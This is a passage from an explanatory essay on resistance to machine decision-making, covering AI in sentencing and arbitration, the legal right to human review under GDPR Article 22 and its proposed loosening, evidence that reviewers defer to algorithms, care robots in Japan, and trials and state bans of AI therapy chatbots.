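Language models may increase the pressure, since they can read a whole file, propose a sentence and write the reasons. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study concludes that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than humans.

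The first result matters because two people who commit the same crime in the same circumstances should not get very different sentences depending on who hears the case. The conclusion about accuracy is weaker because it rests on treating the judges' average as a minimal standard, and on the inference that a model which beats the judges by that standard must be closer to any plausible right answer.

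A model can be closer to the average sentence than judges typically are and still be further from the right one. Suppose five judges impose 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years in the same case. Their average is 6 years, and they differ from it by an average of 2.4. A model that always imposes 7 years differs from it by only 1. But if the judges are generally too harsh and the right sentence is 4 years, the model is wrong by 3 years and the judges by an average of 2.8. Measuring closeness to the average cannot reveal an error that most judges share. A model used in every court would also repeat its errors in every case, whereas the errors of different judges partly cancel out.

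Human and AI judges may also respond to different things. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 American federal judges. The model responded strongly to precedent but not to how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while the judges were swayed by sympathy. People will disagree about whether this makes the model a better judge or shows what it lacks.

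This disagreement limits how far better machines can settle the argument. A machine's bail predictions can be checked against whether released defendants return to court, so it can build up a record that sceptics would have to answer. Sentencing has no such test, because a sentence depends partly on what the offender deserves. Chen and colleagues expect the fairness gap to close most easily where a right answer exists and algorithms demonstrably find it more often than people do. If they are right, the refusal should weaken sooner for bail than for sentencing, even though people now object to both about equally.

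### Assistants in chambers

More than 60% of judges who responded to a survey covered by the *Washington Post* had used AI in their work, according to the legal blogger Althouse (2026), who notes that this counts only those who admitted it. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, calls AI "just an extra set of eyes" and uses it to produce chronologies that would take his law clerks between half an hour and an hour.

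Lawfare, a legal affairs site, describes three unsatisfactory options for American judges: avoid the most advanced models, try them through personal accounts on consumer terms, or use whatever comes with their legal research software. Such use may leave no trace in the court record. Researchers could study risk scores because the recommendation and the judge's decision both went on file. Private conversations with a chatbot are much harder to study, and evidence that judges resist risk scores may not apply to persuasive drafts that are ready to sign.

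The principle that a judge must decide can be hard for a litigant to enforce. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a man sued a Nevada state judge in federal court, alleging that she had relied wholly on AI to rule in his case. He argued that a ruling made without human thought was not a judicial act, and so fell outside the immunity that protects judges from lawsuits. In August 2026, Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the claim because issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and the dispute arose from a case before the state judge. Eugene Volokh, writing in Reason, stresses that the allegation is unproven and that the immunity would apply even if it were true.

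The decision does not make it lawful for a judge to delegate a ruling to AI. Volokh points out that a litigant can still appeal or file a disciplinary complaint. But appeal courts usually consider whether the ruling was right, so a litigant might have few grounds for appeal if the ruling was sound, even if no human had considered it.

Other governments have adopted AI for their courts as official policy. Abu Dhabi planned to introduce a platform covering all of its courts' work over 18 months, starting in September 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi to launch world’s first AI judicial platform in September 2026* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer says the platform's functions include analysing files, finding precedents, helping to draft judicial documents and generating recommendations for judges. Officials promise full human supervision and say that judges will keep their independent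 discretion.

HSF Kramer describes similar ambitions in China, where one system for criminal cases checks evidence and proposes a range of sentences. Singapore's courts use AI to manage cases and to translate documents in small claims, but not to make decisions or predict outcomes. All three court systems leave the decision to a human, but human-washing is a much greater risk when judges see a machine's proposed outcome before forming their own view, as they may in China and Abu Dhabi.

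The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems as high-risk if they help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, or if they are used in a similar way in arbitration. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers must document them and design them for human oversight. Under the Act's preamble, AI may support a judge's decision-making but must not replace it, though the preamble sets no minimum for how much of the thinking the judge must do.

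### The AI arbitrator as a market test

Arbitration is a better test of whether the refusal survives competition, because customers choose the service and pay for it. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that handles about half a million disputes a year, began offering an AI arbitrator in November 2025. According to *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the service was limited to two-party construction disputes decided on documents without an oral hearing. Both parties must agree to use it.

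The parties first check the AI's summaries of their claims and evidence. The AI then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which is the arbitrator's ruling. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it. The developers trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and tested it on over 1,000 simulated cases, according to LawNext, a legal technology site. Before the launch, the Association's chief executive, Bridget McCormack, projected that it would cut the parties' costs by 30 to 50% and the time by 25 to 30%.

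Even so, the AI arbitrator had issued no awards by March 2026, the law firm Quinn Emanuel reported in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The firm attributed this partly to the need for both parties' consent. If 30% of parties were willing to use the service, and one side's willingness were unrelated to the other's, both would agree in only 9% of disputes. A party that benefits from delay has a further reason to refuse.

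Even a small doubt about the result can outweigh the savings. Suppose ordinary arbitration would cost each party $5,000 and the AI would save each of them $2,000. In a dispute over $100,000, a party who thinks a human arbitrator would improve its chance of winning by three percentage points should refuse the AI, because that improvement is worth $3,000. This party may have no moral objection to machines. The first four months are therefore little evidence of whether parties object to machines on principle, especially since contracts that provide for the service in advance take time to produce disputes.

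The Association has since opened the service to commercial cases. Its current description, *AI Arbitrator*, advertises cost savings of 35 to 45% and cites early results for its claim of at least 35% savings in construction disputes. The Quinn Emanuel article that reported no awards as of March also noted much the same claims, so the figures may be based more on simulations than on finished cases. The Association appears not to have published a caseload by early December 2026, so outsiders cannot judge whether customers have overcome their reluctance.

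The human signature is part of what the Association sells. In a video that Quinn Emanuel quotes, the Association said "no one is going to trust an AI arbitrator" that gives an answer two seconds after the parties press a button. Commercial parties are free to agree on many unusual procedures, and a fully automatic service would be cheaper still. The Association apparently expects the loss of customers to outweigh the savings, which is some of the best evidence that the refusal affects what a market offers.

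It is less clear whether the arbitrator who signs the award also decides the case. Before the launch, the Association's chief technology officer, Diana Didia, told LawNext that "the AI is issuing an award" while the human validates and signs it. In the same article, the Association said that the arbitrator issues the decision and does more than review the AI's output. It now states that "only the human arbitrator decides the case". All three descriptions could fit the same procedure, and the parties cannot tell which is most accurate. They do not see the AI's analysis of the main issues or its draft award, so they cannot know what the arbitrator changed.

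The Association's plans for growth could also strain the review. McCormack suggested that lower costs might let it resolve ten times as many disputes and so create more work for human arbitrators. Arbitrators who tested the system got through case materials 30 to 50% faster. Even if that halved the time they spent on each case, ten times as many cases would require five times as many hours. If the Association could not find or pay for those hours, it would have to accept fewer cases or shorter reviews. The 2026 experiments suggest that the public would not think shorter reviews less fair.

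### Holding, for now

As of December 2026, criminal courts were still refusing to hand decisions to risk scores. Judges who had access to the scores kept making their own decisions, with both good and bad results. It is not yet known whether the refusal also extends to AI that drafts rulings, because researchers have not observed what judges do with the drafts.

Arbitration could also let companies get around a refusal to let machines decide cases in court. A company that found courts too slow could write AI arbitration into its contracts. Consent would be a weak safeguard, because the company would write the terms and customers might accept them without reading them. The Association has not gone that far. Didia named disputes between insurers and healthcare providers as the next area of development, and both sides in those disputes are organisations that can look after themselves.

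The most likely change in both settings is that humans will still decide formally while machines decide in practice. No evidence suggests that the public is ready to accept a machine acting alone, but people seem satisfied by a human presence that takes little effort to provide. The Association already collects some of the evidence needed to detect this change in arbitration, because it uses arbitrators' edits to improve the system. It could publish how often arbitrators sign a draft unchanged and how often they correct mistakes deliberately inserted into drafts.

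## The legal right to a human decision, from 1978 to now

In 1974, *Le Monde* exposed a French government plan to link its files on every citizen through a single identity number. The outcry led to the data protection law of 6 January 1978, whose second article is one of the earliest legal refusals to let a machine decide. Under that article, a court assessing someone's behaviour could not base its ruling on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. Public authorities and private firms could use such a profile, but not as the "sole basis" (*seul fondement*) of a decision.

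The refusal probably made little practical difference in 1978, when few organisations had a machine that could replace the clerk. European law later applied the rule to authorities and firms, and added exceptions as automation became more useful. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 data protection directive gave people the right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing" that evaluated, for example, their creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work. A national law could authorise exceptions if it protected the person's interests. Firms could also automate decisions about contracts if they granted the applicant's request, or if they had safeguards such as a chance for the applicant to give his views. A bank could therefore let a machine approve loans without these safeguards, but needed them if the machine was to refuse loans.

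Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, still covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and only those with legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A firm that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state a view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

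France used the exception for laws almost at once. In 2018 it allowed public authorities to make many individual decisions entirely by algorithm, which its 1978 law had forbidden. However, the Constitutional Council ruled that authorities could not rely solely on algorithms that revise their own rules without the authority's control.

### What "solely" leaves out

A firm can escape Article 22 by adding a person to the process. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their 2018 guidelines, which require human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, so a clerk who routinely applies the machine's result does not qualify.

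The guidelines set no minimum time for a review, and applicants seldom know what a clerk did with their file. An applicant refused by a machine alone can demand human intervention under Article 22, but if a clerk approved the same refusal with a click, the firm can reply that a human has already decided.

The EU Court of Justice dealt with a related way around the rule in December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay a debt and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied unfavourable information. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

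If the Court had accepted this, neither company would have owed OQ a proper explanation. The agency knew how the score worked but said it made no decision, and the lender that did decide didn't know how the score worked. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on that score. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

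The Court considered what determines the result, not just who formally makes the decision, which makes its ruling the strongest legal answer so far to nominal oversight. But the Court did not define "strongly". A lender that also checks an applicant's income can argue that it does not draw strongly on the score, and an outsider would need many of its past decisions to prove otherwise. The ruling also did not ban credit scores, since an agency may still rely on one of the three exceptions. In a 2025 case about a woman whom an Austrian phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract, the Court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles behind such a score.

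### Britain reverses the default

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions on any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including their own legitimate interests in many cases. The old restrictions still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, contest the outcome and obtain human intervention.

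For most decisions, a prohibition with exceptions has thus become a right of appeal. The new text is firmer in one respect, because it defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", a test that had previously appeared only in guidance. But it lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, so a government could weaken the test without a new Act.

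The British government said the legislation as a whole would add £10 billion to the economy over ten years. That estimate also covers digital identity services and a map of underground pipes and cables, so it is weak evidence of the value of automated decisions. Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, objected that the change leaves individuals to discover and challenge bad decisions. The objection is strong because people often do not know why an organisation turned them down, and many do not have time to appeal.

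### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission also proposed loosening Article 22, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would rewrite the article as a list of circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also change the exception for decisions "necessary" for a contract. Regulators had read that word narrowly, so a lender could not easily claim that it needed a machine for work its staff could do. Under the Commission's text, the lender could use the exception even if a human could make the decision.

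European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, objected that this moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The three exceptions remained in the text. But a human can make almost any decision about a contract, so if that were no longer an obstacle, most lenders, insurers and landlords could use the largest exception.

National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, at first rejected the change and left Article 22 as it was in their February 2026 draft. EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Part of the change returned in April. The Council's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that keeps the structure of a prohibition but eases the test for contracts. Under the preamble to the Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a firm may automate a decision that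 a human could also take, so it would no longer have to compare automation with a human decision. If several automated methods work equally well, the firm should use the less intrusive one.

The case for the package is mainly about competitiveness. Its backers say it would save €5 billion by 2029, according to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* quotes Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister, as saying the governments' version would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' confederation, wanted more simplification, and its *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* called the Council's retreat a step in entirely the wrong direction. The Council's drafts give legal certainty as the reason for changing Article 22. This is a reasonable concern, because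 a lender that misjudges what "necessary" means may have to defend thousands of past decisions.

Critics dispute who would benefit. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, Berjon argues that dependable protections help markets because people and firms invest and trade where they trust the rules. The privacy group noyb responds to the economic case in *AI*, arguing that large American companies would gain most, since few European firms have comparable data or capital. That argument concerns the package's rules on training AI and applies less well to lending, where a local bank could also save money by dismissing its reviewers. Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the proposal would weaken workers' data rights.

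Foreign competition is a weak reason to change Article 22 for consumer loans. The GDPR also binds foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, so an American lender gains no advantage over a German one by automating its refusals of German customers. Relaxing the rule would save all these lenders money, but that is an argument about cost, not competition. The competition argument is stronger for a European firm that sells abroad and whose rivals can develop their systems in a large home market without such limits.

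Nobody can weigh the savings properly, because the Commission proposed the package without an impact assessment. Many governments complained about this, especially for the definition of personal data and the rules on cookies, according to the Council of the EU's June note *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). Partly for lack of evidence, the Council dropped a plan to let people refuse tracking once, through their browser. The same note records no change to the easier test for automated contracts, although the evidence for that test was no better.

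AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* reports that a group of states led by Germany had the June vote postponed. The governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Germany's reported objections included the missing impact assessment and the cookie rules, so its vote is not evidence of support for human decisions.

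None of this is law. The European Parliament must adopt its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027, and then negotiate with the Council. Members have tabled over 1,000 amendments, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Parliament's joint draft report in June largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions that its civil liberties committee had proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Until Parliament and the Council agree, Article 22 applies as it has since 2018, together with the SCHUFA ruling.

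### Whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

All these rules are based on the assumption that a human reviewer adds something. Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a 2022 review of 41 policies. Some of the policies restricted solely automated decisions, some required officials to keep their discretion, and others required human input to be meaningful. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require. He also thought the policies could do harm by making faulty algorithms seem safe to adopt and letting agencies shift blame to the officials who operate them.

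An experiment with radiologists suggests how large the problem can be. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 of them to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers deliberately made the suggestion wrong for 12 of the 40 test images. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The radiologists were trained and doing their own job with the image in front of them, so they met most of the European guidelines' criteria for a reviewer.

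Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested lending and hiring decisions more directly, with about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy. Some received recommendations from an AI that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair. Both groups were equally likely to follow the recommendations. Even a conscientious reviewer offers an applicant little protection against a biased score if he cannot tell a discriminatory AI from a fair one.

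Reviewers may defer to a person's advice as readily as to an algorithm's. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and found that participants deferred to an algorithm no more than to a human expert who gave the same advice. If so, reviewers would be no more alert if a junior colleague prepared the recommendation instead of an algorithm.

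Reviewers sometimes do better. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child neglect used risk scores, some of which were wrong because of a technical fault. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They had the caller's account and could consult the family's records, so they had other grounds to doubt the score. The judges who overrode risk scores also had evidence of their own.

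Officials may rarely overrule a computer if they lack the time or encouragement to do so, as in Poland's job centres. From 2014 the centres used a computer system to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group. The clerks may often have agreed with the computer, but they also cited lack of time and fear of their superiors as reasons for not changing the category. Poland later abandoned the system.

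Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to show that their reviewers can provide the promised oversight. Neither Article 22 nor the British Act requires this. A lender could cheaply test its reviewers by planting errors for them to catch, a method that could also be used to test arbitrators.

### One refused loan

Suppose an online lender in Hamburg rejects Anna, a freelance translator who wants to borrow €5,000. The lender's model gave her a low score because her income varies from month to month, and it did not account for a two-year contract she signed in spring.

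Under the present Article 22, the lender cannot refuse Anna on the model's score alone unless an exception applies. It could ask for her explicit consent to an automated decision, or argue that automation is necessary for the loan agreement, which is risky if its staff could assess the application themselves. The safest course is to have an employee examine the file before the decision is made. If the employee notices the contract, Anna may get the loan. If he only confirms the score, the refusal still counts as solely automated under the guidelines, but Anna would have to find that out and prove it. If the score comes from an agency and the lender relies heavily on it, the agency needs an exception too.

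Under the test in the Council's drafts, the lender could rely on the contract exception even though its staff could do the work. The model would reject Anna's application, and a human would look at her file only if she asked. In Britain the lender would not need the exception as long as it used no sensitive data. An EU directive on consumer credit, due to apply from 20 November 2026, separately lets borrowers demand an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses them by automated means. Anna would have this right even if a clerk had approved the refusal, but she would still have to request the review.

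Suppose a lender's model rejects 3,000 applicants a month, 300 of them wrongly, and a human review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing every rejection takes 1,000 hours. If the lender reviews rejections only on request and 5% of rejected applicants ask, the reviews take 50 hours, or 95% less time. But if wrongly rejected applicants are no more likely to ask than the others, a human reviews only 15 of the 300 mistakes.

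Reviewers who catch a fifth of the errors, like the least experienced radiologists, would correct 60 mistakes if they saw every file. Flawless reviewers who saw only the contested files would correct 15, or 45 if people wrongly refused were three times as likely to complain. A mediocre check of every file can therefore help more people than an excellent appeal process that few use, though it takes the lender twenty times as many hours at the lower complaint rate.

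## Care: therapy, children and the old

Many care homes and clinics have less choice than lenders about how much staff time to use, because they cannot find enough workers. In 2024 Japan's health ministry estimated that by 2040 the country would need 570,000 more care workers than it had in 2022. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries get even minimally adequate treatment. These shortages create strong pressure to use AI, yet Friis and Riley's respondents found it even more repugnant in childcare and therapy than in adjudication.

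### What Europeans think of care robots

The European Commission's regular opinion poll, Eurobarometer, first asked about robots in 2012. For *Public Attitudes Towards Robots*, respondents picked from a list the areas in which they would ban robots. Care of children, the elderly and the disabled came first, with 60%, ahead of education (34%) and healthcare (27%). Because the list combined children, the elderly and the disabled in one item, nobody can tell how many respondents were thinking mainly of children.

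In later survey waves, people answered a milder question about how comfortable they would feel if a robot provided "services and companionship to elderly and infirm people". In *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel compared the answers of about 80,000 people in 27 countries across three waves, on a scale from 0 (totally uncomfortable) to 9 (totally comfortable).

| Use of robots | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 |
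|---|---|---|---|
| Assisting you at work | 5.09 | 5.00 | 4.17 |
| Performing a medical operation on you | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.19 |
| Services and companionship for the elderly and infirm | not asked | 3.44 | 3.34 |
| Driving you in a driverless car | not asked | 2.71 | 2.87 |

Comfort with care robots hardly changed between 2014 and 2017, while comfort with robots at work fell sharply. We can't tell whether people had softened since 2012, because the question changed and someone may feel uneasy about a care robot without wanting to ban it. Answers also depend heavily on wording. Robohub's *New survey on public attitudes towards robots* contrasts one survey, in which 90% would be uncomfortable with a robot caring for children or elderly parents, with a later one in which 49% wanted robots to help care for the disabled and elderly. People seem to object much less to robots that help carers than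 to robots that replace them, and the same goes for computers that help or replace doctors.

Gnambs and Appel found that attitudes towards robotic assistance were more favourable in countries with more old people. But older respondents were somewhat less comfortable than younger ones with robots for the elderly (a correlation of −0.18 in 2017). Ageing societies may therefore be more willing to automate care than the old people who would receive it.

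### Care robots in Japanese homes

Japan has tried harder than any other country to put robots into care. For more than a decade, its government has subsidised the development and purchase of robots for jobs such as lifting people out of bed, helping them to walk, bathe or use the toilet, and monitoring them at night. Many of the devices are simple. A typical monitoring robot is a sensor in or near the bed that alerts staff when a resident gets up.

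Adoption was slow at first. The anthropologist James Wright, writing in *MIT Technology Review* in 2023, cited a survey of more than 9,000 care institutions, of which only about 10% had introduced any care robot by 2019. For his book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), Wright watched staff at one home try three robots. Carers soon stopped using Hug, a lifting machine, because wheeling it from room to room took time away from residents. Pepper, a humanoid robot, led exercise sessions, but a carer had to stand beside it and copy its movements so that residents would follow. Paro, a robotic seal, was more popular, though one resident became so attached to it that she would not eat or go to bed without it. Staff also had to move, clean, charge, explain and store the machines, so in this home the robots added to the work they were meant to reduce.

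Larger studies have found better results. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka used differences in local subsidies to estimate the effects of adopting robots in nursing homes. Homes with robots employed more care workers and nurses, mostly on flexible contracts, and had less trouble keeping staff. Regular nurses' monthly pay fell, which the economists thought was consistent with a lighter burden, perhaps because of fewer night shifts. Their later study, which followed individual homes over time, found that adopting robots was associated with less use of physical restraints and fewer pressure sores.

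The two accounts probably differ partly because they concern different machines. The economists' later results on employment were strongest for monitoring robots, which let carers skip unnecessary night rounds, whereas Wright's three robots were used directly with residents. Better-managed homes may also be quicker to buy robots, which would explain some of the improvement in quality.

The refusal to leave old people to machines has held in Japan so far, but it has not been tested much, because no home could have replaced its carers with Hug and Pepper. A small rule change shows how pressure may build as the technology improves. In 2024 the government began to let certain private care homes employ 0.9 staff instead of one for every three residents, if they used monitoring devices and met other conditions. A home with 90 residents could then manage with 27 staff instead of 30. The residents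 would still have human carers, but each carer would look after more people.

### The Therabot trial

Machines can already do the central part of a therapist's job, which is to talk. Researchers at Dartmouth College ran the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot based on generative AI and published the results in March 2025. They had developed the chatbot, Therabot, from dialogues written to reflect cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches patients to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

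The trial recruited 210 American adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Therabot was given to 106 of them on their phones, with daily prompts for four weeks and optional use for four more, while the other 104 were on a waiting list. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent appraisal, sets out the results. On a 27-point depression scale, Therabot users improved by 6.13 points after four weeks and the waiting group by 2.63. After eight weeks the figures were 7.93 and 4.22. At four weeks, the effects were 0.84 standard deviations on anxiety and 0.82 on weight concerns, both large by the usual rule of thumb.

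In its publicity, Dartmouth emphasises that Therabot users' depressive symptoms fell by 51% on average. People on the waiting list improved more than two fifths as much, so the chatbot accounted for about 3.5 points on the symptom scale. Some of this may reflect hope, since participants knew whether they had the chatbot. They had answered online advertisements, about 60% had a degree, and roughly a quarter were receiving other treatment. The trial did not compare Therabot with a human therapist, so it shows that Therabot is better than a waiting list but not whether it is as good as a person.

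Staff also read the conversations after the messages had gone out. According to a summary of Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Users sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 26,000 in all, so roughly one reply in 2,000 needed correcting. That rate is low for a trial, but it would be worrying in a product with a million users and no staff reading the conversations.

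Other evidence is thinner. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with 1,301 participants and found a modest effect on depression (0.40 standard deviations) and none on anxiety. Eight of the ten chatbots chose from prepared responses, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

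Kuta and colleagues assigned 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment to a purpose-built therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or neither. After three weeks, both chatbots had reduced depression by nearly half a standard deviation on one of two scales, but neither reliably affected anxiety or well-being. The therapy chatbot did no better than ChatGPT on any measure. With so few participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference, and it used models from 2024. Still, it does not support the idea that only a product designed for therapy can help.

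### Support from ordinary chatbots

Therabot is not on the market. It was still in testing in July 2026, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), and its developers warn that such systems can endanger people in a crisis unless clinicians oversee them. But many people confide in chatbots that nobody has tested for that purpose.

In a survey of about 2,000 British adults, published by the government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and about one in 25 did so daily. In a study of ChatGPT published in September 2025, OpenAI and academic economists classed only 1.9% of messages as concerning relationships or personal reflection. But OpenAI also estimated that year that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations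 with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

Few of these users would say they had replaced a therapist, and most probably never had one. They are the clearest evidence that people may do in private what they say they refuse. A woman can think it wrong for a machine to be a therapist and still tell a chatbot her troubles, because she sees this as only asking for advice.

### What the state bans forbid

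Illinois was the first American state to forbid AI therapy outright. Its legislature passed the ban unanimously, according to OPEN MINDS's *Eyes on AI*, and the governor signed it on 1 August 2025. The *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* has two main prohibitions. Nobody may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed professionals may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or "detect emotions or mental states".

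Therapists may still use AI to schedule appointments, send bills and keep notes, though they need the client's written consent before using it on a recorded session. AI may also draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. The Act sets no standard for that review, so it can become nominal, as it can in courts and lending. The Act is much stricter about therapeutic conversation, which it bars AI from conducting even under supervision, so an Illinois clinic could not offer Therabot even if a psychologist read every message.

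Other states have followed, with rules that vary more than the word "ban" suggests. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. *State laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey published by an app company, omits Colorado and Maine but adds Utah, which permits mental health chatbots under certain conditions. Moen's summary of five of the laws shows some of the range.

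| State | In force | What the law forbids | Maximum penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | Selling what users type, or using it to target advertising | $2,500 |
| Nevada | July 2025 | Presenting AI as a therapist or doctor, or offering AI programmed to give mental health care | $15,000 |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Offering therapy that no licensed professional conducts | $10,000 |
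| Rhode Island | June 2026 | Much the same as in Illinois | No amount stated |
| Tennessee | July 2026 | Advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 |

Most of these laws depend heavily on how a product is presented. CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice, California lawmakers try to set* (2026) describes a chatbot character called "Psychologist" that claims expertise in empathy and active listening. Such a character would clearly face legal trouble in Nevada. A general chatbot that gives the same reassurance under its own name probably would not, because nobody programmed it specifically for mental health care. Illinois defines therapy broadly, as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" mental health, so its regulator could try to include general chatbots. But the Act exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, and a company could argue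 that its chatbot qualifies.

Enforcement falls mainly to state agencies. In Illinois, the Department of Financial and Professional Regulation investigates, holds a hearing and sets the fine. Moen finds that individuals cannot sue under the Illinois or Nevada law, but can sue under Tennessee's through consumer protection law. As with illegal drugs, satisfied users are unlikely to complain. When California considered a similar ban, the Senate Committee on Appropriations could not estimate the cost of enforcement in *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), because it would depend on the number of complaints.

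Companies with a reputation to protect may obey without being fined. Slingshot AI had tested its mental health chatbot on 305 adults in a pilot without a control group (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). After the Illinois law took effect, the company blocked its app, Ash, in the state. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that people who tried to download Ash saw a message in which the company complained that the law had banned apps like Ash and left unregulated chatbots free to do harm. The company has an interest in saying so, but its description of the law's effect is largely right.

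California's own ban passed the Senate by 40 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 74 to 1, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). According to the California Legislature's analysis, the bill's official sponsors included associations of psychologists and family therapists and a health workers' union. Technology companies, hospitals and the state medical association opposed it. Therapists stand to lose income if chatbots replace them, so their support for the ban is weak evidence of principle. The near-unanimous votes are better evidence that politicians see little risk in opposing AI therapy, but a ban harms people who cannot find a therapist, not the legislators who vote for it.

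### Protection, or no care at all

Supporters of the bans can make a good case without claiming that machines are always worse. A therapist can lose their licence, has a duty of confidentiality and must act when a client is in danger. Someone in a crisis is badly placed to judge whether a chatbot's advice is sound, and one bad reply can do irreversible harm. In the trial with the best results, staff read the messages, a safeguard that a company selling a cheap chatbot would have every reason to omit. People who have a therapist now are also at risk, because once an insurer is allowed to count a chatbot as therapy, it can save money by offering little else, and human care could become available only to richer patients.

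The first argument against a ban is that many people have no therapist. Jacobson, who led the Therabot trial, told Dartmouth that there are "nowhere near enough providers to go around". Senator Steve Padilla's office, which argued for the ban, says in *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots* that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few providers. Kuta and colleagues cite average waits of more than three months. A ban does not increase the number of therapists, and it removes products that their makers might have tested and monitored while leaving ChatGPT easily available.

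Much of this disagreement comes from comparing the chatbot with different things. Of 100 people with depression in a rich country, about 23 get adequate treatment, and no trial has shown whether a chatbot is as good as their therapist. The other 77 get inadequate treatment or, in many cases, none. The Therabot trial suggests that a monitored chatbot is better than that, at least for two months. A law could treat the two groups differently by allowing supervised chatbots for people on waiting lists and forbidding insurers to count the chatbots as a substitute for a therapist.

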